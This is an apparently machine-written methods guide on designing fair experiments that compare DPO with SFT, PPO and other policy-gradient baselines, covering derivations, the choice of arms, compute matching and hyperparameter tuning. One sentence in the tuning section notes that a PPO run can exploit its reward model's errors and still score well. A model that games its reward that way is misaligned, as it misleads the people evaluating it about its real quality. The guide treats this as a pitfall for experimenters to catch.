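# How to design experiments that compare preference-based alignment methods with supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient baselines

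## The methods being compared

Alignment training turns a pretrained language model, which has learned only to continue text, into one that follows instructions, answers questions and refuses some requests. Most research comparing alignment methods covers three of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to people's judgements about which of two responses is better, then trains the language model to earn high scores from it, traditionally with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same judgements, without a separate reward model.

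DPO is the newest of these methods. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that it matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF at all, and that it took people until the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made DPO work. That delay matters when comparing the methods, because a method's reputation at a given date partly reflects how well people had learned to run it.

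### Supervised fine-tuning

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. The policy π, meaning the language model in training, gives each response a probability π(y|x). It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so this probability is the product of the token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. SFT takes a response that somebody thought worth copying and minimizes

L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

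In supervised fine-tuning, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of everything in the example, including any mistakes, and provides no direct information about what to avoid. Expert demonstrations are also often harder to collect than relative judgements of quality, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

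In most comparisons, the SFT model is one arm of the study and also serves as the starting point and frozen reference model, π_ref, for the preference-based arms. A poor SFT stage therefore affects every arm.

### The reward model

For preference training, people (or another model) look at two responses to one prompt and mark one as chosen, y⁺, and the other as rejected, y⁻. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that

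P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% preference, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over the preference pairs.

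This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a raw score of 4.1 is meaningful only when compared with the same model's score for another response to that prompt.

### The RLHF objective and PPO

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation averages over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those same responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference. At β = 0.1, a response that is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely under the policy as under the reference incurs a penalty of 0.5 reward units. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is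 accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This stage uses reinforcement learning because gradients cannot flow back through the sampling of discrete tokens. In each iteration of PPO, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each complete response. According to Lambert's *Lecture 3*, every token then receives a small reward of −β times its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

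PPO then estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the token turned out than expected at that point. To do this, it trains another network, the value model, to predict the remaining reward from any position in the text. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward it received, plus the predicted value after it, minus the predicted value before it. If the advantage is positive, the update should make the token more likely.

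The update itself maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. Suppose ε is 0.2 and A is positive. Once ρ passes 1.2 the expression stops growing, and so does the incentive to push that token further on this batch. If A is negative and ρ has somehow risen to 1.3, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the correction goes ahead at full strength. Clipping limits the size of each step, measured against the policy of the last sampling round. The KL penalty limits total drift, measured against the SFT model, which never changes. Papers sometimes write "old policy" for either one, and a reader checking somebody's code should find out which. PPO keeps up to four networks in play (policy, reference, reward model, value model), and each brings its own settings.

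"Policy-gradient baseline" used to mean PPO, but it now also covers REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, which drop the value model. Lambert describes how they differ in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. REINFORCE weights the log-probability of a response by its reward minus some average, such as the mean reward of the batch. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses per prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the mean reward of the others. If four responses have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares responses within a group, but it usually keeps PPO's clipping and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward. All three methods typically give every token in a response the same advantage, while PPO estimates one per token. Many teams that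 train reasoning models on checkable answers now omit the KL penalty, and a baseline trained without it no longer optimizes the objective from which DPO is derived.

### DPO from the same objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and DPO comes from rearranging it. Fix a prompt and define a new distribution that reweights the reference by reward:

q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y

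Substituting q into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ q). The policy does not affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. So the best policy is π* = q. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z, a sum over every possible text. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z cancels. What remains is a preference probability written in terms of policies alone. Put the trainable policy in place of π*, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the DPO loss follows:

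L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Each term inside the brackets is an implicit reward: β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's.

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected response by 3, both relative to the reference model, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is therefore 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was log 2 = 0.69. The gradient on this pair is now weighted by σ(−0.5) = 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, and this weight keeps falling as the margin grows.

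Now suppose the log-ratios were −1 and −6. The margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.47, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, but the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. The loss can therefore fall while the policy moves probability away from both responses and onto text that no annotator saw.

### When PPO and DPO share an optimum

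PPO and DPO start from the same objective, so they should reach the same policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the log-ratio form can represent any reward consistent with Bradley-Terry, up to a constant per prompt, and that rewards differing by such a constant have the same optimal policy. In practice, however, this agreement depends on several conditions. The preferences must follow Bradley-Terry, the reward model must be able to express the true reward, and the policy must be able to express π*. The comparisons must be plentiful and cover the responses that matter, and the reference model must give those responses some probability. Both optimizers must reach their optimum, and the two arms must use the same reference model and KL penalty strength.

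Meeting that last condition may take more than setting β = 0.1 in both arms. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) separates the KL coefficient λ of the RLHF objective from the noise scale s of the annotators, and shows that DPO's coefficient is β = λ/s, so β equals λ only when s is 1. If the PPO arm learns its reward model from the same pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the learned scores already include the noise scale, and equal coefficients still match. But if those scores are then halved to stabilize training, a PPO coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to a DPO β of 0.2.

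The best-known example in which the optimum is not shared comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments also favoured PPO. The example has no prompt, three possible responses, and a dataset with a single comparison, in which y₁ beat y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
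| The policy PPO finds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let a and b be the trained policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂. Their reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is 0 and a is above 0. The remaining probability can go anywhere, so the policy could put 0.9 on y₃, which is not in the data. Under the RLHF objective, the optimal policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β). The reference probability of y₃ is zero, so PPO cannot move probability to it. Xu and colleagues conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be found by PPO.

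The algebra is right, but people often conclude too much from it. The policy (1, 0, 0) minimizes the DPO loss just as well as one that puts 0.9 on y₃, so where the probability ends up depends on how the network generalizes. A real language model also never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. If y₃ has a reference probability of 0.001, PPO's protection depends on the reward model, which was also trained without any comparison involving y₃. If that model scores y₃ one unit above y₁, then at β = 0.1 the RLHF optimum multiplies y₃'s odds against y₁ by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and y₃ gets roughly 98% of the probability.

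PPO and offline DPO still differ in mechanism. PPO samples from its own policy during training, so the reward model and the KL penalty both apply to any odd responses that gain probability. Offline DPO doesn't sample during training, so it doesn't evaluate these responses. In a toy test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low even though its reward model had also misjudged some of them.

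### Where the equivalence breaks down

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that better data does not necessarily fix this. The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a network with finitely many parameters can express only some distributions. Each policy it can express corresponds to an implicit reward, and DPO picks the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons, weighting each kind of pair by how often it occurs. If the true reward is not one of these implicit rewards, the reward DPO picks depends on those frequencies.

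Their example again has three responses, here A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability 1/3. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which also lowers the probability of B. With β = 2, θ = 0.5 fits the comparisons between A and C perfectly. At that value, the probability of A has risen from 0.33 to 0.51, the probability of B, the best response, has fallen to 0.19, and the average true reward has fallen from 1 to 0.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ, as would DPO if most comparisons had been between A and B. The failure occurs even though the data are unlimited and free of errors beyond the randomness that Bradley-Terry assumes, and the reference covers every response. A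 one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, so the example proves that the failure is possible but not how large it is at 8 billion parameters.

Limited capacity can hurt RLHF too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes different combinations of capacity limits, assuming unlimited data and scoring each method by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

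| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Either can win |

Online DPO, which collects fresh comparisons during training, does not reliably close the gap between DPO and RLHF when only the policy model is too weak. When the policy and reward models are too weak in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

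Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy that encodes the same reward has to get every next-token probability right, and those probabilities depend on how each partial response is likely to continue. Learning the policy therefore also takes more data. In a constructed two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error shrinks like k log d / n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d / n. This gives RLHF an advantage when few features matter, though the result depends on an estimator designed to exploit sparsity.

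Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public harmlessness model as the true reward and three seeds per condition. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model. Because these models are small, old and deliberately weakened, the direction of the differences matters more than their size. Shi and colleagues also classify earlier studies by the same scheme, and attribute DPO's win in the original DPO paper to a weak reward model. That may well be correct, but their theory allows either method to win, so it can explain any result afterwards unless the study measured the quality of its reward model separately.

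*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that the two methods optimize the same thing if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives each chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This claim goes too far because its proof relies on the DPO loss falling when probability shifts towards a chosen response. That happens when every annotator always picks the same side, whether or not the paper's condition holds. Under Bradley-Terry, some annotators pick the other response, so the loss has its minimum at the true reward gap, and the equality in the first row of the table holds without that condition.

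Their observation that both methods improve on the reference in relative terms is still useful to an experimenter. Suppose the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 30 higher than the chosen one, a gap that a difference in length can easily produce. With a true reward gap of 2 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy narrows the log-probability gap by 20, to 10. The implicit rewards then rank the pair correctly, but the model is still about 22,000 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

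## Choosing the question, the arms and what to hold fixed

Asking whether DPO is better than PPO combines several questions, because an ordinary DPO run and an ordinary PPO run differ in at least five ways. PPO uses a different loss function, trains on fresh responses instead of stored ones, relies on a separate reward model, can use prompts that nobody has labelled, and usually takes more compute. If PPO wins by two points, we can't tell from the score alone which of these differences caused the gain. Identifying the cause requires pairs of arms that differ in one respect, or as close to one as the methods allow.

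### Five questions inside one

A comparison of the loss functions needs the same kind of data in both arms, so the DPO arm has to be online too. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the best and worst. The PPO arm gets the same prompts, reward model and number of samples. Comparing two offline losses is easier, since both arms can use the same file of pairs. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, using five seeds each, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO. One averaged 4.1 points more but still missed the strict significance threshold, so the losses may well differ by amounts too small to detect with five seeds.

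To compare online with offline data, a study can train one arm with DPO on stored responses and the other with DPO on fresh ones. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. Both arms had the same SFT checkpoint, loss, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst. The online arm performed better, but its responses came from the policy instead of the original writers, and its preference labels came from the reward model instead of human annotators. A further experiment helps to separate the effects of these two changes. When the stored responses also came from the SFT model and GPT-4o chose the winners, online DPO from that model only roughly matched offline DPO. The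 online arm also drew its samples in a single round from its starting policy, whereas PPO draws new ones for every batch, so a study should report how often it refreshes its samples.

An experiment can compare an explicit reward model with DPO's implicit reward without further training. Both score the same n responses from the same policy, and a judge compares their top choices. Swamy and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, which adds up token log-probabilities as DPO does but has no reference model. Accuracy on held-out pairs was highest for the explicit reward model and lowest for DPO's implicit reward, and the quality of the selected responses followed the same order as n grew.

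Testing whether extra unlabelled prompts help requires two online arms with the same reward model, one limited to the prompts in the preference pairs and one that also uses the unlabelled prompts. When Swamy and colleagues ran this comparison for online DPO, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

The last difference is compute, and the natural comparison is between DPO as usually run and DPO given as much compute as the other method. Swamy and colleagues compared two epochs of offline DPO with one offline epoch followed by a round of online DPO, and the online round again did better. However, the online round also used the DPO model as its new reference, so the model in that arm could move further from the SFT model.

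Method names can hide these distinctions. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, keeping a 2-billion-parameter base model and the reward models fixed. DPO ranked in the top group, but PPO did not. However, the version of DPO tested collects new preferences during training, so the result compares online DPO with PPO and doesn't show how either would perform against DPO trained on a stored dataset.

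### The ladder of arms

Six arms cover most of these questions. Each has its own comparison arm, which is not always the one directly above it.

| Arm | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | | The starting point |
| SFT continued on the chosen responses, for as many steps as DPO | SFT model | More training on these prompts and responses |
| Best-of-n: the SFT model writes n responses and the reward model picks one | SFT model | Whether the reward model can recognize better responses |
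| DPO on the stored pairs | Continued SFT | Learning from the contrast with rejected responses |
| DPO on fresh policy samples, ranked by the reward model | DPO on the stored pairs | New responses, with the reward model's labels |
| PPO with the same reward model | DPO on fresh samples | The optimizer |

Best-of-n is mainly a diagnostic, since it needs n responses for every test prompt. If picking the best of 16 doesn't improve on the SFT model, the reward model is probably at fault, and a poor PPO result with that reward model is weak evidence against PPO. If best-of-16 does well and PPO doesn't, the PPO run is the first thing to check. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model also has a known upper bound, which is useful when choosing checkpoints.

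### Why continued SFT belongs in the study

Suppose the SFT model scores 50 on a test and DPO raises its score to 56. The chosen responses in the preference data may come from a stronger model, and their prompts may resemble the test. If continued SFT on those responses would have reached 55, learning from preferences added one point, and the other five came from more training on good examples. Without a continued-SFT arm, researchers would credit all six points to DPO.

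The SFT control can also score far below the starting model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a preference dataset in which even the chosen responses came from models weaker than the one being trained. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses lowered that average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. DPO therefore scored 8.4 points higher than continued SFT but only 0.6 points higher than the untouched model. Reporting only the first difference would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to run DPO at all, so the experiment needs both baselines.

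Geng and colleagues also reversed the pairs and paired responses of equal quality, two controls that take little extra work and that more studies could copy. In a toy experiment, they measured quality by the number of bold section headings, and the starting model wrote 5.9 per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
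| DPO preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO on pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

The equal pairs left the model almost unchanged, so DPO training by itself did not produce the headings. The jump to 81, where the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, also shows that DPO can go far beyond anything in its data.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of fully open models, describes the same pattern in a large training run. Further SFT on reasoning traces from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made the SFT model worse. But DPO improved the same model when it used those traces as the chosen responses and outputs from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones.

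The experiment should also compare the SFT and DPO arms directly. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), human judges preferred the model trained with SFT and DPO to the baseline on 45.8% of prompts and preferred the baseline on 12.7%. The model trained with SFT alone had a slightly higher win rate against the same baseline, so the first result is not good evidence for DPO. DPO had made some responses worse, but when judges compared the two trained models directly, it had clearly helped on more prompts than it had hurt.

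### What to hold fixed

- The base model and SFT checkpoint. All arms should start from one saved file, and the preference arms should use that same file as their reference.
- The prompts and pairs. DPO trains on the same pairs as the reward model, and PPO draws its prompts from them, unless extra prompts are the thing under test.
- The reward model. Best-of-n, online DPO and PPO should share one, trained only on the study's own pairs. A downloaded reward model may bring in hundreds of thousands of labels that the DPO arm never saw.
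- The generation length. If PPO stops its samples at 512 tokens while the stored pairs contain answers of 2,000, the arms learn different lengths, and many judges favour longer answers.
- The compute, or at least a record of it for every arm.

Li's study runs every algorithm in one codebase, with the same model family, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, but the training data differed between arms. The SFT arm learned from GSM8K's reference solutions, while the preference arms learned from pairs of responses the model had written. SFT beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (54.4% to 49.1%) but lost at 7 billion (76.4% to 83.9%). Li attributes the reversal to scale. The reference solutions may instead have been better than what the small model could write and no better than what the large one already wrote. Formatting also contributed, since the 7-billion-parameter SFT model lost 3.9 points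 to answers in the wrong format. An SFT arm trained on the chosen responses from the preference pairs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Some quantities cannot all be matched across methods at once. A DPO step on 32 pairs processes 64 responses, while an SFT step on the same prompts processes 32, so matching the number of steps leaves the number of tokens unequal. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) carefully handles a similar problem. Its method compares preference pairs with one another and takes about twice as many optimizer steps per epoch as DPO, so the paper trained the baseline for a second epoch. This nearly equalized both the steps and the number of sequences that contributed gradients (242,560 and 243,040), but the new method still ran 486,560 extra sequences through frozen models and took 1.24 times as long as the baseline.

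### Equal labels or equal compute

The hardest choice is whether to give every arm the same labels or the same compute. Using the same labels suits a team that has paid for 20,000 human judgements and wants to get the most from them. Using the same compute makes more sense when a model supplies labels cheaply and processor time is the main expense.

Comparing these methods requires a rough estimate of compute. Running D tokens through a model with N parameters (one pass) takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, and a training update takes about 6ND, or three passes, according to the formula in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026). *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) accordingly counts four passes for each on-policy response, one to generate it and three to train on it. PPO with policy, reference, reward and value models of equal size needs at least nine, because the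 reference and reward models each process the response once and updating the value model takes another three. One DPO pair takes eight, because each of the two responses requires an update and a reference pass.

By this count, one PPO response takes about as much compute as one DPO pair. Most of the extra compute comes from drawing many samples. The online DPO arm of Swamy and colleagues drew 25 samples per prompt. If all responses have the same length, it needed 25 passes to generate them, 25 to score them and 8 to train, for a total of 58, compared with 8 for offline DPO, even though both arms took the same number of gradient steps. Operation counts can also understate the difference in running time, because a model generates tokens one at a time. In Li's experiments, online reinforcement learning took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters.

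Extra compute does not always help the arm that receives it. *Olmo 3* trains DPO for a single epoch and tunes the dataset size, because early stopping turned out to matter. Training DPO for five epochs to equalize compute could therefore hurt its performance. It is fairer to cap compute and let each arm use up to that limit on epochs, samples or a wider hyperparameter search.

For most small studies, it is better for the main comparison to hold labels equal across arms, report compute beside every score, and include one additional DPO arm with PPO's compute budget. If the arm that uses less compute still wins, the choice between equal labels and equal compute hardly matters.

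### Ivison and colleagues' design

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) remains the best template for such a study, although its base models are now old. It starts with Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, and varies four things in turn: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for PPO. It scores every model on 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills.

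They first trained DPO on 14 preference datasets. The SFT model averaged 56.8, and the DPO models averaged from 51.5 with votes from 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a set of model-written responses scored separately on several aspects of quality. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The datasets ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs, so this stage doesn't separate the effects of data quality and quantity. But size wasn't decisive, since HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, did about as well as HH-RLHF, with 158,530.

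For the algorithm comparison, they took five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 examples, the size of UltraFeedback. The 2023 Chatbot Arena set had only 20,465. They trained DPO directly on each dataset. For PPO, they fitted a reward model to the same examples and drew the training prompts from the same dataset. PPO also generated its own responses, but both methods had the same number of labels. The first two columns below give the change from the SFT model after training on UltraFeedback, and the last two give PPO's score minus DPO's.

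| Skill | DPO, UltraFeedback | PPO, UltraFeedback | PPO minus DPO, mean of five datasets | Range over the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 |
| Reasoning | +3.1 | +4.2 | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 |
| Coding | +0.8 | +2.6 | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 |
| Truthfulness | +12.7 | +14.9 | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 |
| Safety | +0.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 |
| Instruction following | +8.6 | +10.2 | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
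| Average | +4.2 | +5.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 to +1.2 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but coding was the only skill on which it did better every time. PPO's safety advantage comes entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO lowered safety more than PPO did. Across the other four datasets, PPO is 0.2 points behind on safety.

Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters, with UltraFeedback as training data, raised the average score of best-of-16 sampling by 4.2 points on tasks that require longer answers. PPO's overall average rose by only 0.6, from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from mathematics. A larger mixture of training data improved the 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO did slightly worse with it. The best-of-n arm showed that the larger reward model was better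 and that the difficulty lay in passing its improvement on to the policy. The PPO results alone could have suggested that the larger model was hardly any better.

Changing the prompts helped in one narrow case. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into the general set lowered the overall average for every reward model tested.

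Ivison and colleagues rank the four factors in the order data, algorithm, reward model, prompts, and recommend PPO with UltraFeedback and the large reward model. They repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model. (Their text gives DPO the lead in that check, but the scores put PPO ahead.)

The algorithm comparison has three arms: SFT, DPO and PPO. It has no arm that continues SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, so we can't tell how much of DPO's 4.2-point gain came from training on those responses. It also has no arm that runs DPO on fresh samples, so the 0.7-point difference between PPO and DPO combines the effects of the optimizer, the fresh responses, the explicit reward model and the extra compute.

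### What later work has changed

Later results support the importance of data, and Geng and colleagues make the finding more specific. They replaced Tülu 3's preference data, built with strong models and a GPT-4o judge, with pairs of responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Average performance matched the original recipe's. The quality gap between the two responses in a pair mattered more than the quality of the chosen response, as long as the chosen response was not much worse than what the model being trained could write.

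PPO's lead now seems less due to PPO itself. Swamy and colleagues got an advantage from training online with DPO's own loss, and Spangher and colleagues ranked online DPO and simple REINFORCE methods above PPO. The second study's judge was right only about 70% of the time, and each comparison used 200 prompts, so the order within its top group is not very reliable. Both studies used small models, and Li found that some results reversed between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is a reason to run the final comparison at the model size of interest.

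Large projects increasingly run these methods in sequence. *Olmo 3* applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and reports that reinforcement learning gains more after DPO than directly after SFT. In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7 but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised both scores, to 72.5 and 89.0. For such a pipeline, the useful comparison is between SFT followed by reinforcement learning and the same sequence with a DPO stage in between.

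### A small study, filled in

The example experiment below measures how much of PPO's lead over DPO remains once DPO also trains on fresh samples. It uses 20,000 labelled pairs, and every arm has the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model as its starting point and reference. The arms that need a reward model share one of the same size, trained for one epoch on those pairs. Responses are capped at 512 tokens, every trained arm gets three seeds and an equally large hyperparameter search, and 1,000 prompts are held out for testing. The main comparison, chosen before any training, is between PPO and the version of DPO that trains on fresh samples. Compute is given in thousands of passes per run, including 120 for the reward model in arms that use it.

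| Arm | Training data | Compute | Compare with | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 0 | | Starting point |
| Continued SFT | 20,000 chosen responses, one epoch | 60 | SFT model | A gain means that the responses are worth copying |
| Best-of-16 | Pairs, for the reward model only | 120 | SFT model | No gain means repairing the reward model before running PPO |
| DPO | 20,000 pairs, one epoch | 160 | Continued SFT | A gain comes from the contrast between responses |
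| DPO with a larger budget | The same pairs, up to five epochs | Up to 800 | DPO | A gain means that one epoch was too few |
| DPO on fresh samples | Four new responses per prompt; the best and worst form a pair | 440 | DPO | A gain comes from new responses and the reward model's labels |
| PPO | Four new responses per prompt, all scored | 840 | DPO on fresh samples | A remaining gain comes from the optimizer or its extra compute |

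## Tuning every method fairly

The example study gives every trained arm an equally large search over hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as β and the learning rate (which controls the size of each update). If one arm gets a careful search and another runs once with settings copied from an old paper, the comparison partly measures how much tuning each arm received.

### How an undertuned baseline loses

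Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's test scores vary across reasonable settings in a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3. Researchers try 20 settings for their own method and one for the baseline. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method scores about 55.6 and the baseline about 50. The researchers would then report a gain of 5.6 points that came entirely from trying more settings.

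| Settings tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 52.5 |
| 9 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 55.6 |
| 60 | 57.0 |

Part of that gain is real, because some settings train better models. The rest is luck, because scores also depend on the random seed and on which prompts are in the test. If settings and luck contribute equally to the variance, half the 5.6 points will disappear, on average, when somebody repeats the winning setting with a new seed and new prompts.

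This can happen without bad faith. People know their own method well, notice when it isn't working properly and fix it. They have less reason to suspect a problem when a baseline performs badly.

### Rules for a fair search

Every arm should get the same search budget, and the study has to state whether it measures that budget in runs or compute. In the example study, a DPO run takes 160,000 passes and a PPO run takes 720,000 once the shared reward model has been trained. Twelve PPO runs therefore use 4.5 times as much compute as twelve DPO runs, or enough for 54 DPO runs. Equal numbers of runs are a sensible default, and the DPO arm with the larger compute budget can use the extra for a wider search.

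When tuning budgets differ, a complete list of scores still allows a fair comparison. Suppose four runs of one method scored 50, 52, 53 and 57. Across the six possible pairs of these runs, the better run scores 54.8 on average. If the other method had only two runs, its best score should be compared with 54.8, not 57.

The search also needs its own prompts, separate from the test set. A study with 1,000 test prompts can set aside another 500 for validation, use those to choose every setting, and use the test prompts only for the final models. The same judge can score both sets. It's riskier to choose PPO runs by the scores they get from the reward model they were trained on, since a run that has exploited that model's errors will also score well.

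Finally, the paper should report every setting tried and its result. Readers can then check whether the best setting is at the edge of the range searched. If it is, a better one may lie outside that range.

### PPO before and after tuning

In 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while companies with successful chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that this discrepancy was partly due to badly configured PPO runs. They trained CodeLlama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved with at least one of five programs. Each PPO row adds one change to the row above.

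| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Judged by its first run alone, PPO would have seemed to ruin a model's programming ability. Advantage normalization subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation, so the size of an update no longer depends on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches help when successes are rare. If 2% of programs pass, a batch of 64 samples contains about one success, while a batch of 512 contains about ten. The moving reference is an exponential average of the policy's past weights, so it follows the policy slowly.

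Xu and colleagues attribute the largest benefit to batch size, but in this table advantage normalization adds more at every difficulty level. That may be partly because normalization was added first, when there was the most room for improvement. Unlike the other changes, the moving reference loosens the KL penalty as training proceeds, so the PPO arm no longer optimizes the same objective as a DPO arm with a fixed reference.

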